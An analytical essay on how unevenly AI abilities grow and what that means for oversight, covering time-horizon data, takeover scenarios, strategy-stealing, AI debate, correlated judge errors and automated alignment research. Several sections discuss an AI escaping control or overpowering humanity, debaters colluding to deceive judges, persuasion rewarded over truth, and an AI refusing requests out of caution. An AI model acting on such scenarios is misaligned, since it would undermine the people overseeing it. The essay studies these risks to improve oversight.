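METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not make a model superhuman at two-hour tasks, since people can complete those too, but comparing horizons across domains can show whether abilities grow at the same speed.

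METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success declined with task length as it does in METR's own software tests. In those tests, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed about 35 percent of the time on two-hour ones. METR warns that this assumption can cause large errors.

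In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other domains. At one doubling every four months, a horizon takes a little under two years to grow fiftyfold. This lag is a real example of the head start described in the previous section.

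Self-driving progressed much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months compared with about three for contest mathematics. If those rates continued for five years, self-driving would improve eightfold and contest mathematics about a millionfold. METR used a different method for driving, based on the average distance or time between failures, so the absolute values aren't comparable, but the change in method can't easily explain such a large gap in growth rates.

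METR found no domain where growth was clearly slowing. But researchers may build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect progress soon, and benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. The domains with the slowest progress are therefore the most likely to be missing from the benchmarks. In a September 2026 version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

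Growth rates also change within a domain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability by the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the estimated doubling time for this length falls from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That raises the growth rate from about 2.8 times per year to about 5.9 times. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

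Epoch AI's general index did not speed up in the same way. Its best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points per year, according to Epoch AI. Cyber ability may therefore have improved faster than the average. But an average over many benchmarks changes little when one ability improves sharply, and the general index leaves out some of the tests in Epoch AI's cyber index. The scales also differ, since a straight line on the general index may correspond to exponential growth in task length.

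AI ability in software engineering seems to have grown at least as fast as cyber ability did before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, with the same 80 percent threshold and without Mythos Preview. The two fields need similar skills, so the surge in cyber ability may partly reflect gains in software engineering.

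AISI says it is too early to know whether the faster growth will continue. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The areas where AI improves fastest are often the first where researchers run out of tests that can measure the improvement.

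### Where AI already leads

Board games have the longest record of superhuman performance. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, 19 years later, in 2016. In 2003, six years after his defeat, Kasparov could still draw matches against leading chess programs. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was more than 600 rating points ahead of the best human Go player six years after Lee's defeat.

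The lead in Go thus grew much faster than the lead in chess had at the same stage, which fits the view that lagging abilities can catch up. But the self-play that made Go programs strong also improved chess programs such as AlphaZero while Go was catching up. Nobody can say precisely how the two leads compare today. Top chess programs rarely play people under normal conditions, and they draw many of their games against one another, which limits the rating differences between them.

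Science tests have shorter records, and comparing the models' leads across them depends heavily on the scale used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field answer about 81 percent correctly and the best models about 95 percent. On the chemistry questions of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, experts score about 43 percent and the best model about 81 percent. The lead in percentage points is larger on WMDP chemistry, at 38 compared with 13 on GPQA Diamond. But the lead measured by errors is larger on GPQA Diamond, where experts make about 3.5 times as many as the model, compared with 3 times as many on WMDP chemistry. These experts are not the best in the world, and both tests reward broad recall, which is easier for a language model than for a specialist.

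The lead on GPQA Diamond can't exceed 19 points. If the lead on a harder test grew towards the same figure, the two leads would appear to converge even if the underlying abilities were still moving apart. Krakauer's fitted curve put the ceiling for GPQA Diamond at 92 percent, which the best models have already passed, so estimates of where scores will level off are also unreliable.

All of these leads also come from systems that are still worse than people in some domains, and often from different systems. KataGo, for example, plays Go but can't answer a chemistry question. To observe whether leads converge in a system that is superhuman in every domain, researchers would need one model family that outperformed people in many domains for several years, on tests where none of its models could get a perfect score.

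## Whether people gain anything from a superhuman AI's relative weaknesses

Better tests might one day show that a superhuman AI's lead over people is much larger in some abilities than in others. Knowing its weakest abilities might not make people any safer, because they would still be worse than the AI at those.

### The argument from efficiency

Suppose a chess engine plays middlegames at a rating of 3,700 and endgames at 3,300, and its opponent is a grandmaster who plays both at 2,850. The grandmaster should exchange pieces early to reach an endgame, where the engine is weaker. If the Elo formula applies to each phase separately, this raises the grandmaster's expected score from less than 1 point per hundred games to about 7, which still loses the match by a wide margin. An engine that could assess its own play might also avoid the exchanges.

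The argument is stronger if the AI is efficient relative to humans, meaning that human advice can't improve its performance. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a wiki entry on levels of machine ability, concludes that such an AI will see any opportunity that a human sees. If a person can think of a way to exploit one of the AI's relative weaknesses, the AI can think of it too and prepare for it.

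Many reassurances about AI depend on something it can't do, such as talking a guard into opening a door, running a laboratory or keeping a secret plan on track for years. These reassurances would no longer hold for an AI that beat the best human at all three. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, similarly argued that if people merged with machines, the human half would contribute nothing and become a bottleneck, and the machine would eventually remove the human from control.

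*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an online essay, compares people's future position to that of chimpanzees. According to the essay, chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few very specific ways, but they survive only because people let them. People would not have even a few such advantages over an AI that was superhuman in every domain.

But an AI can foresee a threat and still be unable to stop it. A chess engine that starts without its queen may evaluate the position more accurately than its opponent and still lose. Similarly, an AI might foresee that people could switch off its power supply but be unable to prevent it. The argument from efficiency defeats plans that depend on the AI overlooking something. Plans that depend on people starting from a stronger position could still work, although Arbital warns that a strongly superhuman AI might overcome even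 a large disadvantage.

The argument also fails if the AI is superhuman but not yet efficient. Arbital roughly estimates that chess computers always beat people by 2006 but did not become efficient until about 2016. An AI that surpassed people in every domain might go through a similar period, when people could still spot some of its mistakes and exploit them directly. A human player did this to KataGo, even though KataGo was much stronger on average. An AI's exploitable mistakes might last longest in the domains where its lead was smallest.

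A reader commenting on the chimpanzee essay predicted that even very skilled AI systems would keep doing some things that looked stupid and harmed their own interests. They would learn to avoid situations where this happened, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a very large project would still include tasks they did badly. On this view, people gain the most from weaknesses the AI can't work around.

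People can also benefit from an AI's relative weakness without exploiting it themselves. An AI could be better than any person at a skill and still not be good enough at it for its plan to succeed. The weakness might also let another AI catch mistakes that people would miss. The argument from efficiency doesn't rule out either benefit, because it only compares the AI with people.

### Tasks too hard for a superhuman AI

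Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must work. The best human team has a 50 percent chance of success at each of the first four steps and a 2 percent chance at the fifth. An AI has a 99 percent chance at each of the first four and a 20 percent chance at the fifth. The AI is superhuman at every step and about 150 times as likely as the human team to complete the whole plan. But its chance of success is still only 19 percent, almost entirely because of the fifth step. Perfecting the other four would raise it only to 20 percent.

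An AI's incompetence gap is the distance between what it attempts and what it can do reliably. The essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that even a superintelligence would have one, because there is always a harder problem to attempt. People mostly learn by trying things and failing. An AI can avoid some failures by reading about how others failed, but nobody has recorded any failures at a task that is completely new.

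A commenter on the essay objected that a dangerous plan might not involve any of the hardest problems. People might be able to carry it out if they had a thousand years to think, could make a hundred first attempts at once, and needed only one to work. In the example above, a hundred independent attempts would make the AI almost certain to succeed and would give the human team a 12 percent chance.

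This objection is strong if the attempts are independent. But if they all failed for the same reason, such as a missing scientific fact, more attempts would not help. An early failure could also alert people and make later attempts harder.

Another commenter expected mistakes to disappear almost completely at extreme levels of intelligence, because an AI could practise in simulations. It would build these up from atoms to molecules, cells, people and eventually the world. Such a simulation might need little data, because its millions of identical parts would follow the same rules. It would still need accurate rules and enough computing power. The commenter also acknowledged that an AI could not simulate a smarter superintelligence without building it.

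The essay argues that the incompetence gap is not reassuring. Wiping out humanity would not remain difficult for a superintelligence for long, so its mistakes would reduce the risk of a deliberate attack only slightly and briefly. It could also kill people by accident, for example while attempting some very advanced physics, and they would not be able to recognise the error beforehand. The essay does suggest that the gap might restrain an AI that knew some actions could destroy it in ways it didn't understand. Such an AI might become cautious and refuse some of the things people asked it to do.

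How hard it is to defeat humanity also depends on how people respond. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that a moderately superhuman AI with no extraordinary powers could still win because of human incompetence. In the five-step example, a bad enough human response could make the hardest step easy.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged present-day AI may be less likely to escape human control, because it can't carry out complex plans across many domains without people to fill its gaps. An AI that was superhuman in every domain would not depend on people in this way, since they couldn't do any step better than it could. It might still fail at a step that was too hard for it, and that could benefit people indirectly. But people couldn't exploit this weakness directly, and the failure would protect them only if the plan was harmful and its failure was not.

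### Rivals that also have AI

An AI's opponents could include people with their own AI systems. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a contest between such people and unaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what people want. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. By influence he meant resources, such as money, that their owners can later use for many purposes.

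The name comes from an argument in game theory. Suppose the second player in tic-tac-toe had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Suppose people control 90 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AIs control 10 percent. If both sides' resources grow by 10 percent a year, these shares never change. But if AI is less useful for human goals, so people's resources grow by only 5 percent a year, the two sides will have equal shares after about 47 years. People will be about ten times richer by then, but their share will keep falling.

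Uneven growth is plausible because AI may be better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, such as profit, than vaguer ones, such as keeping the public well informed. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to measure how well an AI pursues each goal. It compares the AI with a process that picks at random from the best fraction q of all possible ways of acting, ranked by how well they serve the goal, with simpler ways counting for more. If the two do equally well, the AI's optimization power for that goal, in bits, is:

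optimization power = −log₂ q

An AI has 10 bits of power for a goal if it does as well at that goal as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of the possible options, and each extra bit halves that fraction. Suppose people have 8 bits for both profit and public information, while an AI has 20 for profit and 10 for public information. The AI is superhuman at both, but it helps people who want profit much more than people who want an informed public. Strategy-stealing works best if the AI has similar power for all the goals that people might give it.

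Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, also objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He added that if their AI follows their short-term wishes, it may repeat their mistakes, and unaligned AIs could take advantage of them.

Christiano replied that people's AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement about which resources were worth having would reflect everything the unaligned AIs knew. People could ask their AI to gain flexible influence for them and keep them in control of it, without having to understand the strategy themselves. His reply works only if the AI can tell what people would want if they fully understood the situation, which may be one of its weaker abilities. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like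 a good idea at the time.

Computer security shows what happens when AI helps one side more. Suppose attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws. If the attackers find a flaw first, they exploit it, and if the defenders do, they fix it immediately. Each side finds flaws at random, the attackers at rate a and the defenders at rate d. The chance that the attackers find any given flaw first is:

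a / (a + d)

Before AI, a is 1 and d is 9, so attackers find 10 percent of flaws first. The table shows how this changes when both sides use the same AI. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack improves | Defence improves | Flaws that attackers find first |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Not at all | 10% |
| 50-fold | 50-fold | 10% |
| 50-fold | 5-fold | 53% |
| 5-fold | 50-fold | 1% |
| 50-fold | 5-fold, with ten times as many defenders | 10% |

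If attack improves 50-fold and defence 5-fold, the AI is superhuman at both, but the defenders are much worse off than before. Going back to human defenders would not help, because the attackers would then find 85 percent of flaws first. The defenders would have to run ten times as many copies of their AI to restore the original balance. If defence improved 50-fold and attack 5-fold instead, the AI would be just as uneven, but software would be much safer.

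Defenders may also be able to use the stronger ability. If AI finds flaws 50 times as fast as people do, defenders can run it on their own software before releasing it. They would then be at a disadvantage only in tasks that attackers don't have to do, such as repairing a flaw without breaking something else, and the strategy-stealing assumption would fail by less than the table suggests.

Even an AI that is efficient relative to humans could have weaknesses that are obvious to another AI. Competition between AIs could therefore let people benefit from weaknesses they couldn't exploit themselves, but only if at least one of the competing AIs is working for them. If none is, people may be bystanders to the conflict, as chimpanzees are to human wars.

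### Power without judgement

An AI might be much better at building things than at judging whether anyone should build them. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many difficult philosophical questions right. He listed five ways this might happen:

- People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
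- People work out what makes philosophical reasoning good, a subject called metaphilosophy, and program that into AI.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before settling space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking about the questions.
- AI obeys its users, and enough of them care about getting philosophy right to produce a mostly good future.

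Dai thought that competition, coordination failures and flaws in people's judgement would make it hard to complete any of these without something going wrong. A reader asked whether a fairly good future required so much philosophy. Dai acknowledged a significant chance that it didn't, but thought it unwise to rely on this.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah debated the argument with Dai in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Dai expected AI's philosophical ability to lag behind its technical ability because technology is in greater demand. Engineers can also check their ideas with experiments, while philosophers have no comparable test. AI developers can therefore improve technical ability much further without it going badly wrong.

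Shah was more optimistic. He said that people are only just capable of philosophical progress, so AI may have more room to improve on them there than in technology. He also expected AI to have a similar balance of abilities to people because it would develop in a similar way. He pointed out that a lot of philosophical writing is available online, but Dai replied that there is at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing.

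Shah also questioned whether AI would make the gap worse. Technology may already be advancing faster than philosophy, so AI adds to the problem only if it makes the gap grow faster. This is a fair test, but neither of them had the measurements to apply it. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, returns to the question of whether such a lag is inevitable.

Dai's most persuasive point is that people who don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning good can't easily tell whether an AI that seems to be helping with philosophy is actually misleading them. Shah thought an obedient AI could help people work this out, but they would then have to judge that help as well. Another commenter suggested avoiding irreversible decisions based on philosophical answers. This would give people time to correct mistakes, but the missed opportunities would be enormous.

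Morris and colleagues see a more immediate danger in systems that code superbly but lack common sense, because such systems might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life and follows orders, sometimes too literally.

An AI that was superhuman in every domain would have more common sense than any person, so it would not be a golem in this sense. But it might do much more than any person. Suppose it is half as likely as a human expert to overlook a disastrous consequence of an action, but takes 50 times as many equally risky actions. The expected number of disasters would then be 25 times as high. Better judgement would reduce the total only if it improved faster than activity grew, or if the AI recognised when to slow down.

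Poor judgement can also be a sign that an AI has learned the wrong goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that some kinds of incompetence are reasons to worry more about AI. For example, if trainers rewarded philosophical arguments for sounding convincing, an AI might become extremely good at persuasion without learning to tell which arguments were sound. People might then think it was just bad at philosophy and not notice how persuasive it had become.

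Dai's argument and the Golem Problem both suggest that unevenness would still matter once an AI was better than people at everything. But they don't show that people could benefit from that unevenness, directly or indirectly. In both cases, people would be better off if the lagging ability were stronger.

### When a lagging ability adds to the danger

A lagging ability lowers risk if the AI needs it to cause harm, and raises risk if anyone needs it to prevent harm. A lag in some abilities does both. For example, an AI that lagged in designing experiments might be unable to create a new virus, but it might also take longer to develop a vaccine against an existing one.

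A weakness also doesn't protect anyone if the AI can do harm without using that ability. Yampolskiy argued that an AI needs to surpass people in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, requires both reasoning and specialist knowledge. These claims are compatible, because an AI could need several skills for an attack without needing most of its other abilities.

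An AI's weakness at strategy could both protect people and endanger them. One commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* thought that the first AGI might be a good engineer but a bad strategist, which would make it less likely to succeed at taking over the world. But it might also build a more capable superintelligence without realising that its successor's goals conflicted with its own, and the successor might be a good strategist.

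## Oversight by AI systems with different strengths

A programmer reviewing an AI's code can reject it when they know enough to see a mistake. An AI that exceeded people in every domain would also be better at reviewing, so a human would be the weakest reviewer available on any subject. People could still have one AI review another. How well that worked would depend on how good the reviewing AI was compared with the one that did the work, and two AIs that both far exceed people could still differ a lot in ability.

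### Producing and checking

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Suppose a delivery driver wants a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one may take an enormous search if the map has hundreds of towns. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory.

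The abilities to produce and to check answers can also develop separately. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which uses the same route puzzle as a test, proves that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by at most a constant factor. A model that almost never found a route could therefore learn to check routes well and still almost never find one.

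In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. Each graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. This is easier than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would already match its own success rate. But to exceed that rate, each model must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

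Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. *The Future of Facts* mentions reports of models that generate better than they verify. Some human work is also harder to check, such as a ten-year company plan, which takes a few weeks to write but ten years to test.

Producing and checking are therefore best treated as two domains, each with its own margin over people. Suppose two AIs have Elo scores for both, and the best human scores 0 on each. System A scores 800 at producing and 400 at checking, and System B scores the reverse, so both lead the best human by 600 on average. A system with a higher producing score does better work, but the remaining flaws are harder to find. The table shows the chance that the checker finds a given flaw, using the Elo formula with the checker's checking score as the player's rating and the producer's producing score as the opponent's.

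| Checker | Flaws found in A's work | Flaws found in B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1% | 9% |
| A | 9% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 91% |

A and B have the same average but are not interchangeable. If A introduced 10 flaws in a project and B introduced 30, about 9 of A's flaws and about 3 of B's would remain after each reviewed its own work. If B reviewed A's work instead, 5 of A's flaws would remain.

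If every AI score rose by 400, the percentages for A and B would stay the same, but the human's would fall to 0.1 and 1 percent. The AIs' lead over people determines how much people can find by themselves. Whether an AI can do the checking for them depends on the difference between the AIs' producing and checking scores, which is a form of unevenness above the human level.

Some evidence supports the assumption that models that are better at producing work leave subtler flaws in it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics.

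### Debate and other methods

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than both the model alone and their own unaided performance. Some of that gain probably came from people noticing the model's errors, and nobody could count on them to do so if the model were superhuman in every domain.

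*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods that researchers have proposed. In self-critique, a model looks for flaws in its own answers and points them out to its supervisor. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check. In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to predict their preferences. Its feedback helps train a more capable model, which can then help train the next.

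In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to recognise the flaws a debater points out, rather than find them alone.

Elasky and colleagues tested a variant in which one AI proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker AI judges whether it is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which there is no critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

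The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three successful pairings, and about equally good in the other two. How much better the critic was at checking than at producing answers did not predict the result. A judge therefore gains from a critic that checks better than the judge does, even if that critic is worse at checking answers than at producing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

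Both A and B would easily meet this condition if the judge were human. But the judges in the successful pairings also treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two failed pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and accepted its objections on its word. People might do the same with a superhuman critic, since they often couldn't follow its argument well enough to check it.

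### Whether checking keeps pace

As AI improves, both producing and checking should get better, but perhaps at different speeds. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. Every model gets a separate Elo score for each role. They assumed that skill in a role, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

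- E = E₁ if g is at most g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is at least g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above g₂, a model already plays as well as the game allows, as happens in tic-tac-toe. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill.

The two roles can have different values of α. Suppose an overseer and the system it oversees are evenly matched, and both then gain 1,000 points of general ability. If α is 0.5 for overseeing and 0.1 for defeating oversight, the overseer gains 400 points on its opponent and wins 91 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. If the two values are swapped, it wins only 9 percent of the time.

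For debate, Engels and colleagues treated the judge as the overseer and the debaters as its opponents. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which reflect people's preferences between models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, judging skill rose with general ability, but debating skill stayed flat. They had expected debating skill to stay flat because the debaters work against each other. The patterns were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither skill changed much with general ability.

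They also modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time with the best number of steps. Although the slopes favour the judge, this form of debate would be only slightly better across that gap than tossing a coin, which would be right 50 percent of the time.

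The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that debaters oppose each other, although capable ones might cooperate to deceive the judge. It also assumes that no position is easier to argue for reasons unrelated to its truth. The researchers told models to act as opponents instead of training them to. The chain calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that the lines continue without levelling off, and nobody has data from systems that are superhuman in every domain.

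Human judges pose a further problem because their general ability doesn't rise with each new model. They could keep judging debates about as accurately as they do now if debaters' skill stayed flat, but they would fall behind if it began to rise.

### Persuasion and human judges

The skill most likely to cause this is persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured it in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

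The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

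| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, and the others from pooled results. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

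Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its measurable lead over them, like the fast proofreader's in the earlier example, was in how much it could produce.

The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to face-to-face meetings or to people who know each other.

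The most worrying result for oversight is that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Conversations with more factual claims also changed people's minds more. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So if people reward an AI for convincing answers, they may train it to make more claims, whether or not the claims are true.

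Debate can reduce this danger because both sides can use persuasion. Suppose arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point Elo advantage with a human judge. If the debaters are equally persuasive, the judge is right 64 percent of the time, however persuasive they are. But if the debater defending the false answer is 400 points more persuasive than its opponent, the judge is right only 15 percent of the time. Debate therefore needs well-matched debaters, which is a reason to use two copies of the same model.

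Evidence from human judges partly supports this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI adviser, which might argue for either answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

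An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still low when there are only two possible answers. But the debaters could write no more than 100 words per turn, so they had little chance to overwhelm the judge with claims. That limit resembles the one that removed the AI's lead in the persuasion study. Human judges could impose it on a superhuman AI too, though it would also limit how much the AI could explain.

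Two earlier studies reached similar conclusions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AIs than after talking to one AI adviser. When a single adviser argued against the initial beliefs of people with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, and concluded that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This helps judges only where the AI's beliefs are right. In a domain where its ability lags, an AI might be most convincing when it defends a mistaken belief.

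### Judges that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model are evenly matched as debaters, but they also share its weaknesses. Suppose judge J misses 2 percent of the flaws in software and 30 percent of the flaws in designs for experiments. An identical copy misses the same flaws, so adding it lowers neither rate. Judge K, a different model, misses 30 percent in software and 2 percent in experiments. If K's mistakes are independent of J's, the two together miss only 0.6 percent in each domain. Even if J missed every experimental flaw that K missed, the pair would miss only 2 percent of the flaws in experiments.

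Unevenness is an advantage here. Two judges that each missed 16 percent in both domains would have the same average as J and K, and together they would miss about 2.6 percent if their mistakes were independent. Judges with opposite weaknesses, like J and K, would miss less because each is strong where the other is weak.

Whether real models complement each other like this depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

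similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 91 percent, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's version of the score also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option.

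Researchers had nine models judge other models' answers to several thousand difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41 percent.

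Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, presumably because the smaller model's answers contained information that the larger one lacked. On average, the smaller models were about 4 points more accurate at the start, but the larger ones finished about 3 points ahead.

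When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, however, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice tests, so they may not apply to long arguments or scientific work.

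Later studies used newer models and found that large panels add surprisingly little. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for how many independent judges they are worth is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they did not meaningfully beat the best single judge. A correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors would give that result, and at that level even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average correlation in forecasting, 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

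Combining different models is still better than combining near-copies, because different models' errors are less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Humans seem to gain more than AI judges from combining their answers. Carro and colleagues found that a vote weighted by confidence raised human groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, while no method of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement.

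The cause of a lagging ability probably matters more than the number of judges. If one company concentrates on software agents and another on mathematics, their models may cover each other's weaknesses. But if an ability lags because results take years to arrive, it will probably lag in every company's models, and a panel of those models could agree on a wrong answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging judges' scores reduces the errors they don't share but cannot by itself remove the ones they all make.

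### Automated alignment research

AI systems may also help design the training that makes other AI systems safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this at Anthropic in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad model behavior, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and inventing facts. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small model.

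Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions or a further test that the researchers held back.

The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on the held-back tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

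Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the same ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. This is modest evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least against failures that people already know how to measure.

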